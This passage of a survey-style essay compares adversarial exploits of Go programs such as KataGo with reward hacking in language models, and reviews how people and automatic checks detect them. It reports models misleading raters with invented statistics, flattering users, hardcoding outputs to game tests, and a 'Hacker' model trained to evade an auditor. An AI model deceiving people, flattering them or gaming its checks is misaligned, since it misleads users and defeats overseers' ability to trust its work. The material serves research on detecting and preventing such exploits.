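The first condition means that the added stones barely change who is winning. The second means that the program's move changes the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Each added stone also had to be worth about as little as a pass and lie inside territory one side already held, and the original good move had to remain good. The researchers also ran a second kind of attack, on the program's estimate of its chances instead of its move, which succeeded if the estimate was wrong by at least 0.5.

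An average game offered about 600,000 positions to check, far too many for a slow judge. For attacks on the estimate, the researchers filtered the candidates using $V(s)$, the judge's estimate for $s$, which it had already calculated. In a successful attack, the program's estimate for $s'$ differs from the judge's by at least 0.5, and the judge's estimates for $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most 0.1. The program's estimate for $s'$ must therefore differ from $V(s)$ by at least 0.4. More than 99% of the candidates fail this check, so the judge never has to examine them.

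Lan and colleagues easily misled four leading programs playing without search. They found a losing move in 92% of games for KataGo and in 96% or 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. The games included some between programs and some between professionals. With a stricter threshold, the attack also worked in 87% of amateur games from a popular Go server, so the errors do not depend on the unusual boards that the cyclic adversary creates.

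They used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself to test the effect of search. The table shows the share of games in which at least one attack on KataGo succeeded.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Chose a losing move | Misjudged its chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 68% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but the detailed results give 68%. Either way, the success rate was falling, and 50 simulations is far fewer than the 4,096 visits at which the cyclic adversary still beat KataGo almost every time.

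The researchers also asked three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, to examine 100 of the examples. In 90% of them, the players quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless. They could see that every new move was a blunder when the attacked program had used no search, but could confirm this for only 70% of the moves when it had used search, because search avoids obvious blunders but not subtle ones. The players had seen the original good move as a hint, so the figures do not show how often they would have spotted the mistake unaided.

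These boards contain no long trap and need no bizarre opening. But Wang and colleagues object that the input is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and adding a stone of each colour makes that history imply that KataGo has just wasted a move. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

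Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They noticed that the attack often succeeded because the network relied too heavily on the last move. They had the network evaluate each board twice, changing the order of recent moves the second time so that different moves came last. They then averaged the two sets of move probabilities. For KataGo without search, this cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

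The odd history therefore explains some of the errors. It may explain more than these figures suggest, because half of each average still came from the original order. To use such an error in a real game, an opponent would have to create the position with its own moves. Lan and colleagues could not steer a program into these positions and leave that as an open problem.

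## How readily do people notice each kind?

Noticing an exploit can mean discovering that a system has a weakness, or seeing what is wrong in a particular game or answer. People were slow to discover the weakness in Go programs, but a competent player can see the fault once the attack has been played. Researchers have known for years that reward models overrate length and agreement, yet a reader often can't tell when a particular answer is overrated for these reasons.

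### Years of play without the ring attack

Wang and colleagues do not know of anyone who exploited either of KataGo's weaknesses between its release in 2019 and the attacks of 2022. Yet many people studied its play closely, because they used it to review games and suggest better moves.

People probably had little reason to try the moves that expose this weakness. Someone who faces a stronger opponent tries to play good moves, and these seldom produce a large ring that is in danger. If one did arise by chance, the player would have had to notice that KataGo was neglecting it and then find the moves to surround it. Reviewing the game with KataGo would not have helped much, because the program would have reported a near-certain win until just before the capture.

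Wu had already seen Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo make this misjudgement. But it is an exploit only if an opponent can force the program into a position it misjudges, and discovering that this was possible took an adversary trained for the purpose.

Wang and colleagues describe similar work from about the same time by Timbers and colleagues (2022), who trained an adversary against a private replica of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Both groups found a way to beat a fixed program by training an adversary against it, while years of ordinary play against KataGo had turned up nothing. This suggests that people had missed such exploits because they lacked a method of searching, not because they were careless.

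Confirming the weakness was much easier than finding it. Wu and many others in the computer Go community reproduced the ring attack after its publication.

### A strange move may be a strong one

Once White has closed the outer ring, a competent player can see that the black group is in trouble. White then captures the group and removes its stones from the board, and the final count determines the winner. Earlier in the game, though, observers mainly have one side's odd play to go on, which is an unreliable sign that something is wrong.

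The best-known odd move in computer Go was a good one. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to a white stone on the fourth. Conventional teaching held that this gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side. The commentators on the English-language broadcast were surprised, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

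Move 37 and the adversary's opening against KataGo both look bad by the standards of human play. An expert who dismissed both at first sight would have been right about the opening but wrong about move 37, so appearance alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

AlphaGo's success may have made KataGo's errors harder to recognise, because players have learned that a strong program sometimes finds good moves they miss. When KataGo doesn't defend a threatened ring, a spectator could reasonably suppose that it has calculated further ahead than they have. Nobody seems to have tested this on spectators, but the amateurs in Lan and colleagues' experiment could not confirm every blunder that programs made while using search.

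If KataGo loses a group that an ordinary player would have saved, it has made an error, however mysterious the opponent's play. To learn whether the opponent is strong, we have to watch it play others. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, while the adversary lost to a novice.

### Raters with three minutes

An answer to a question has no capture at the end. A reader who suspects it has to check it, and checking takes time and knowledge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how well people manage this before and after a model goes through reward training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training.)

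The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide if it was correct. The students could write tests and run the program. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgements.

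For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model that imitated human judgements of this kind of argument, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. They had no suitable reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

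The table shows how often the raters judged wrongly and how often they approved a wrong answer. The second measure covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before | Raters' errors, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
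| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but raters approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The raters seemed to try at least as hard after the models were trained. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

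Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the output. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterwards it argued consistently for its choice and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations from the text. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

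None of these features looks abnormal, because a good answer also makes a consistent argument with figures and quotations. But the study also made the exploits very hard to recognize. Raters had three minutes to judge a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Even before reward training, raters got over 40% of two-option questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

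A more serious problem with the comparison is that major bugs may account for much of the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded this after reviewing the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They say the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and made the model very likely to exploit reward errors. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute the general argument that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

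The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary reward training does. The raters' results before training depend less on the disputed step. They show that people in a hurry approve many wrong answers even when no one has optimised those answers to persuade them.

### Do users know when a chatbot is flattering them?

Wen and colleagues could check their raters against an answer key. Personal advice rarely has one, and flattery may be hardest to recognise there. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such flattery with 2,405 people in the United States.

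In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family gathering three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a single reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

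People who got the supportive version rated the quality of its replies 9% to 15% higher. They also became more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes.

Participants often described the supportive model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that such descriptions were about equally common for both versions of the model. According to Stanford's own account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

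That reading goes a little beyond the experiments. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody had to tell the two apart. The comparison model in the live conversations was not neutral, since it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If people call both models objective equally often, they may be missing slant in either direction rather than flattery in particular. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and they found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild support.

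Stronger evidence shows that suspicion gave people little protection. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. Replacing a detached tone with a warm, chatty one made no significant difference to their judgement either. The reply influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective.

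Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's account that users know chatbots flatter. But a user can know this and still not recognize a flattering reply. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model took the user's side in language that sounded like analysis, calling the behavior "unconventional" and saying that it seemed to come from a real wish to understand the relationship.

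### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers are better placed than a single user to notice a bias of this kind, because they see many answers, run tests and employ people who know what to look for. They can still miss one, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

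The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the evidence pointed in different directions:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
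- In A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI relied on good numbers despite a vague unease, and it now says this was the wrong decision.

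The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the complaints that followed. In one case, reported by Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

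The review process had therefore missed a problem that the public noticed within three or four days. OpenAI doesn't explain why the A/B tests had not shown it, but the size of the audience is a likely reason. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If one in 100,000 of them met a grotesque example and complained, there would be 5,000 complaints. An A/B test on a small group might include no such case, and if it did, the complaint would barely change an average that was favourable overall.

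The complaints also show that sycophancy is sometimes easy to recognise. Praise for hunger is obviously wrong to almost anyone. Milder cases are harder to recognise, and they are surely much more common.

### What thousands of answers reveal

A mild bias can be undetectable in one answer but obvious in a large collection. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers. A judge with no bias about length picks the longer answer half the time, while one with a slight bias toward length picks it 57% of the time. Seeing the judge pick the longer answer once is almost no evidence of bias, because that choice is only 1.14 times as likely with the bias as without it.

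After 100 pairs, the biased judge will have picked the longer answer about 57 times. An unbiased judge would average 50, but chance commonly moves that count by five either way, so the observer still can't be sure the judge is biased. After 10,000 pairs, the counts are about 5,700 and 5,000, and chance commonly moves them by only 50. The difference is now too large to attribute to luck, although no single choice looks more suspicious than before.

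Cheng and colleagues used the same principle to measure sycophancy in 11 language models. They collected 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong and asked each model for a verdict. On average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A model that did so once might have a point, since forums make mistakes. Disagreement with the forum in half of 2,000 cases, and always in the poster's favour, is a pattern. (Every post in the set had gone against the poster, so a model could not err the other way. The researchers also used general requests for advice, on which the models again endorsed the user far more often than people did.)

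Observers have to count the right thing. OpenAI had plenty of user reactions from its A/B tests, but these recorded whether users liked the answers, not how often the answers agreed with users who were wrong. More data of the same kind would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Observers also need to know what rate an unbiased judge would produce. Such a judge would often prefer longer answers, for example, because they are often better. Edited pairs supply that baseline for length, and the forum's verdicts supplied one for the disputes.

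In Go, one game in which KataGo loses the ring is enough to prove that the error exists, without a baseline for comparison. Many games are needed only to learn how often the attack succeeds.

### A judge who makes the same mistake

The usual check on a reward model is a person who reads some of its favourite answers. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $f$ the amount of some irrelevant feature in it, such as flattery. Suppose the reward model and the person score it as

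$$r = q + b f, \qquad h = q + c f$$

where $b$ and $c$ say how much each of them overrates the feature. The person notices a problem only through the difference between the scores:

$$r - h = (b-c)\,f$$

If the reward model overrates flattery and the person checking it doesn't, $c$ is zero and the person can see the whole error. If both overrate flattery equally, their ratings don't differ however much of it the answer contains, so the check finds no error.

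Adding more raters of the same kind makes the problem worse, because a majority vote cancels out their individual slips but not the mistake they share. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of approving a certain persuasive wrong answer. A panel of three will approve it by majority about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

This matters for reward models because they learn from people's choices. Raters are least able to notice the errors that a model has accurately learned from similar raters. People are much better at noticing errors that the model developed itself. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people mostly rejected added jargon that reward models rated far more favourably, and anyone can recognise gibberish that a reward model scores highly. An exploit is hard to recognise when the reader would make the same mistake, and ordinary-looking text is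 only a partial sign that they would.

Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human too, so a developer who reads a few samples may be fooled along with the raters. The GPT-4o testers are a partial counterexample, since they sensed that something was off while ordinary users rated the model well. The testers may have noticed because they had a written standard in mind, OpenAI's Model Spec, as well as their own enjoyment of the conversation.

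People can avoid the error without being cleverer than those who make it. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from panels of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The Reddit readers who judged a poster to be in the wrong were also ordinary members of the public, but they weren't involved in the conflict. Someone who sees through a flattering reply to a stranger may well accept one about their own quarrel.

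## Which automatic checks catch each kind?

A person can read only a small sample of a policy's answers, but a program can check every one. Gibberish and flattery differ so much that a measurement suited to one can miss the other completely.

### The probability of the text

The simplest check uses a language model to calculate how improbable an answer is. Longer texts are always less probable, so the check averages over tokens:

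$$s(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found averages about 10.1 nats per token under Llama 2-chat. Assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary would give 10.4. Fluent text usually averages only a few nats or less, so a filter could reject the string and still accept normal answers.

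The filter will almost never catch flattery. "What a thoughtful question!" is a very probable sentence, and adding it to an answer may even lower the average. A threshold strict enough to reject the flattery would also reject most plain answers.

An average can also miss some gibberish. If a 1,000-token answer contains 50 tokens of nonsense at 10 nats each and its other tokens average 1 nat, the whole answer averages only 1.45 nats. Repetition also lowers the average, because language models assign a fragment a much higher probability once it has appeared several times, and Zhang and colleagues' gibberish repeats constantly. A filter that scored short stretches separately and kept the worst score should catch both.

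The KL penalty applies much the same measurement during training, so its results suggest how much probability can help with readable exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on three exploits, measuring how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its answers were, and how often its programs gamed visible tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

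| Training | Gives in to the user | Average length | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Reward training, no defence | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| With an average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 tokens | 40.6% |

The KL penalty prevented about 40% of the increase in sycophancy and length, and a quarter of the increase in gaming. It also lowered the score on the researchers' measure of helpfulness by 9 points. A stronger penalty would presumably prevent more of each exploit, but also more of the useful changes.

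In Go, a filter for improbable moves would flag the adversary's opening, but it would also flag AlphaGo's move 37. The warning would also be of little use to KataGo, which has to reply to any legal move.

### Disagreement among reward models

If a search finds gibberish that exploits one reward model, other reward models may well give it a low score. Developers can therefore use several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores or subtract a penalty when the scores differ.

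Averaging scores, like taking a majority vote among raters, cancels individual errors but not shared ones. A penalty for disagreement also misses shared errors, because they affect every score alike.

For example, suppose a search attacks the first of five reward models and finds some gibberish. The five models might score the gibberish at 5, −2, −3, −1 and −2, and all score a flattering answer close to 1.2. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average lowers the gibberish from −0.6 to about −3.5, but the flattering answer only from 1.2 to about 1.1.

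Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested to what extent real reward models share the same errors. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. They repeated this at three model sizes and on three tasks.

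On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more, including on answers that the other reward models scored much lower.

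Ensembles of five reward models improved best-of-N selection of summaries. The researchers compared each chosen summary with one from the starting policy. A single reward model's choice won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

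The ensembles did not stop several readable exploits, which appeared whether training used an ensemble or one of its members. After reward training, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

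Part of the reason is that the models learned from the same choices. Raters had slightly favoured summaries that were longer or copied more, and any model that fits the data well will pick up those preferences. This explains the preference for lists less well, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer another reason. Ensembles tend to capture uncertainty about close decisions, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. Suppose all the training summaries have 20 to 40 words, and the longer ones are slightly better. Every model may learn that more words are better, and nothing in the data shows where the trend stops. If a policy then writes an 80-word summary, the models can all extend the trend and give it a high score.

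An ensemble can still reduce readable exploits when its members only partly share the errors that cause them. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, averaging several reward models prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy. Disagreement between models is best at catching faults that only one of them has, so Adv-RM uses it to search for those faults.

Go programs can share errors too. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all badly misjudge large rings, so comparing their evaluations would often miss the error. Extra search is a better check, but it isn't reliable even at ten million visits.

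### Unfamiliar patterns inside the reward model

A reward model computes thousands of intermediate numbers before it produces a score, and these numbers can be very different for two answers with the same score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model called InfoRM that makes these differences easier to measure.

InfoRM first compresses an answer into a short list of noisy numbers, $s$, and then calculates the score from that list alone. For an answer $y_w$ that people preferred to $y_l$, training maximises

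$$\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)-\gamma\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting people's choices. The second penalizes it for making the list differ from standard random noise, which would contain no information about the answer. The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. The model therefore tends to keep only the information that helps it predict those choices.

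The researchers then measured how far each answer's list lay from those of answers written before reward training. If $\mu$ is the average of the earlier lists and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, the distance is

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This is called the Mahalanobis distance, and it accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, a shift of 5 units counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Miao and colleagues assume that the ordinary lists roughly follow a bell curve in many dimensions. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be at least that far from the average.

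The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of common faults, including excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and verbose or repetitive text, and had it label which answers were exploits. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers it labelled as exploits were clear outliers, while other answers stayed close to the earlier ones. When the researchers trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. A developer could use that rise as a signal to stop training.

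The result matters because many of these faults appear in fluent text. A model can refuse a harmless request in perfect English, and a probability filter would pass the refusal. But the researchers don't name flattery among the faults, so the result doesn't show that flattery also stands out.

The method also depends on how InfoRM processes the answers, since outliers inside an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to exploits. For the statistical test, the researchers filtered the ordinary answers to fit the bell curve better and transformed the lists in a way that made exploits easier to distinguish. Both steps could make exploits look more distinct from ordinary answers than they would in unprocessed data. The test also compares answers with those the policy gave before reward training, so it could miss a fault that was already common then.

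Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea to best-of-N selection. They train a small network to reproduce the internal numbers that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. The network should do this well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones, so they subtract its error from the score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

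Here $T$ is the reward model's internal numbers, $P$ is the small network's prediction of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The small network was trained on a language model's answers to school mathematics problems, then tested on new problems of the same kind and on two harder sets. The table shows how often the answer selected from 512 candidates was correct.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
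|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the reward model alone reached 79.3% with fewer candidates but fell to 71.5% with more, because the extra candidates gave it more chances to pick an answer it overrated. On the harder tests, taking the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. Familiarity may work like a vote, if the language model's typical answers are right more often than its unusual ones.

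In one example of what the penalty catches, the problem is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do, and the correct answer is 100 pounds. One response worked through four numbered steps but halved the wrong person's amount and got 50. The reward model scored it above 99.8% of all the responses. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th out of 1,000.

Yu and colleagues think the response was unfamiliar because it did not end with the answer in the required format. The penalty therefore probably didn't detect the arithmetic mistake. A verbose wrong answer in the correct format might have kept its high rank.

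Flattery could escape this penalty for the same reason. The small network learns from the language model's own answers, so if that model often flatters users, the network will treat flattery as familiar. An unfamiliarity check seems more likely to catch large rings, since they are rare in KataGo's training games and produce distinctive activations in its network. But nobody seems to have tested whether such a check would detect them in time for KataGo to respond.

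### Directions in the writer's own network

A check can also examine the model that writes the answer. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure doubt in a language model while it reasons. The method finds one direction in the model's internal state that makes words of doubt more likely, and another that makes words of certainty more likely. Subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that represents doubt. A check can compare the model's state at any token with this direction, without any labelled examples of wrong answers. Pushing the state in that direction made the model hesitate even on simple questions.

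The method also applies to concepts other than doubt, because different words give different directions. Braun and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it can help detect reward hacking. In principle, it should work best when the model represents its behavior as a trick, as it might when tampering with a test. It may find no sign of a trick if the model has learned to treat flattery as ordinary politeness.

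### Counting a known feature

Eisenstein and colleagues used a pattern-matching program to count lists, and it caught the excess that an ensemble of five reward models had missed. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends similar measurements of length, confidence and sycophancy on the trained policy's own answers, alongside the usual tests. A program can also find closed rings on a Go board, but it has to check whether each ring is in danger of capture.

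These counts don't use a reward model, so they can't share its errors. But someone has to know what to count. Eisenstein and colleagues chose their features after looking at the trained policies' outputs. Hardly anyone had a reason to count rings before the attack on KataGo.

Developers can also test a reward model for known biases before using it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, compares a reward model's scores for pairs of answers, one with the suspected feature and one without. In its built-in test, a Skywork reward model penalised confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM, another reward model, rewarded both. But the test used only two pairs for each feature. Skywork models usually preferred confident wording in Fein and colleagues' much larger tests, so a handful of pairs can give the wrong idea of a model's biases.

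### Whether a detector for length also finds sycophancy

Nobody can list every exploit in advance, so a detector is more useful if it also catches kinds it wasn't trained on. Beigi and colleagues tested this with two networks trained against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to score highly with a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal numbers to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the Auditor would catch gibberish.

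The researchers could not assume that every high-scoring answer from the Hacker was an exploit. They gave each one a suspicion score,

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far its reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred. $C$ compares two changes in the reward model's internal numbers, both starting from the answer that people rejected. One change leads to the preferred answer and the other to the Hacker's. If the changes point in the same direction, $C$ is 1 and the suspicion score is zero, however high the reward.

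This rule makes it harder to train the Auditor on errors that raters share. If people preferred an answer because it was flattering, a more flattering answer may continue in the same direction and look genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may need other methods.

They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with high rewards. On average, the reward model gave the genuine answers 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. GPT-4, judging only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal numbers therefore contained information that its final score did not.

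AUC measures how well the Auditor carries over to other exploits. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Auditor averaged 0.82 across the three kinds of exploit. When it trained on length and was tested on sycophancy, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. When it trained on either of these and was tested on gaming of code tests, or the reverse, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

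A detector trained on length therefore finds a good deal of sycophancy. The researchers also used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during training. An Auditor trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178. The exact accuracy is less certain, because the paper also reports false alarms and misses below 9% for all three exploits. Those rates would require an AUC of at least 0.85, so they probably come from a different test.

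Detectors can fail to generalise even within one kind of task. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained detectors on programs that had successfully cheated by exploiting tests they could edit. The detectors recognised other successful cheating with an AUC of 0.882 to 0.987, but only 0.133 to 0.650 when they had to recognise attempts at a shortcut, successful or not. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked an attempt as less suspicious than an honest solution.

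The 333 successful examples were a narrow sample, since 80% came from three problems. That may not fully explain the reversal, which remained when the researchers matched the coverage of the training examples. Detectors trained on attempts rather than on successful examples recognised attempts with an AUC of 0.962 to 0.998.

Differences in labelling also make it hard to compare detectors across studies. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets related to reward hacking, each of which had its own labels and way of testing. A detector that does well on one dataset may have learned what that dataset's creators counted as an exploit, and another group may have labelled the same examples differently.

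## Does repairing one exploit remove the weakness behind it?

Developers who learn of an exploit can train the victim on examples of it. If the old attack then stops working, the victim may have learned a general lesson or only those examples. To find out which, someone has to search the repaired victim for exploits again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) did this for three repairs to Go programs.

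### Training KataGo on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on threatened rings by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. As online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the KataGo network released in May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But Wang and colleagues kept training the adversary against that network until it won nearly half its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this training with two later networks. The table gives the results, with 600 visits for every adversary.

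| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developers made a second repair by adding positions from both attacks on the December network to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU days. It learned to make KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring, and it was still improving when they stopped.

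That adversary also won games against older networks. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the adversary trained against that network did. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before the second repair, but the earlier search had settled on a different ring.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of its games against an unrepaired KataGo with ten million visits, and none of the later adversaries did as well against repaired versions with 65,536 visits. But an amateur could have defended against all of these ring attacks in the same way. The adversary's stones inside the ring have few liberties and no way to gain more, so KataGo only has to capture them before it loses the ring.

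Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, because the attack software would have needed extra work to run them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a network from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how vulnerable KataGo is now.

### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on superko rather than rings. Superko forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly adds a stone, which lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before the gift. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

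KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu says he examined the network's outputs in these positions and found that they don't vary with the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape appears fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and superko almost never affects the right move.

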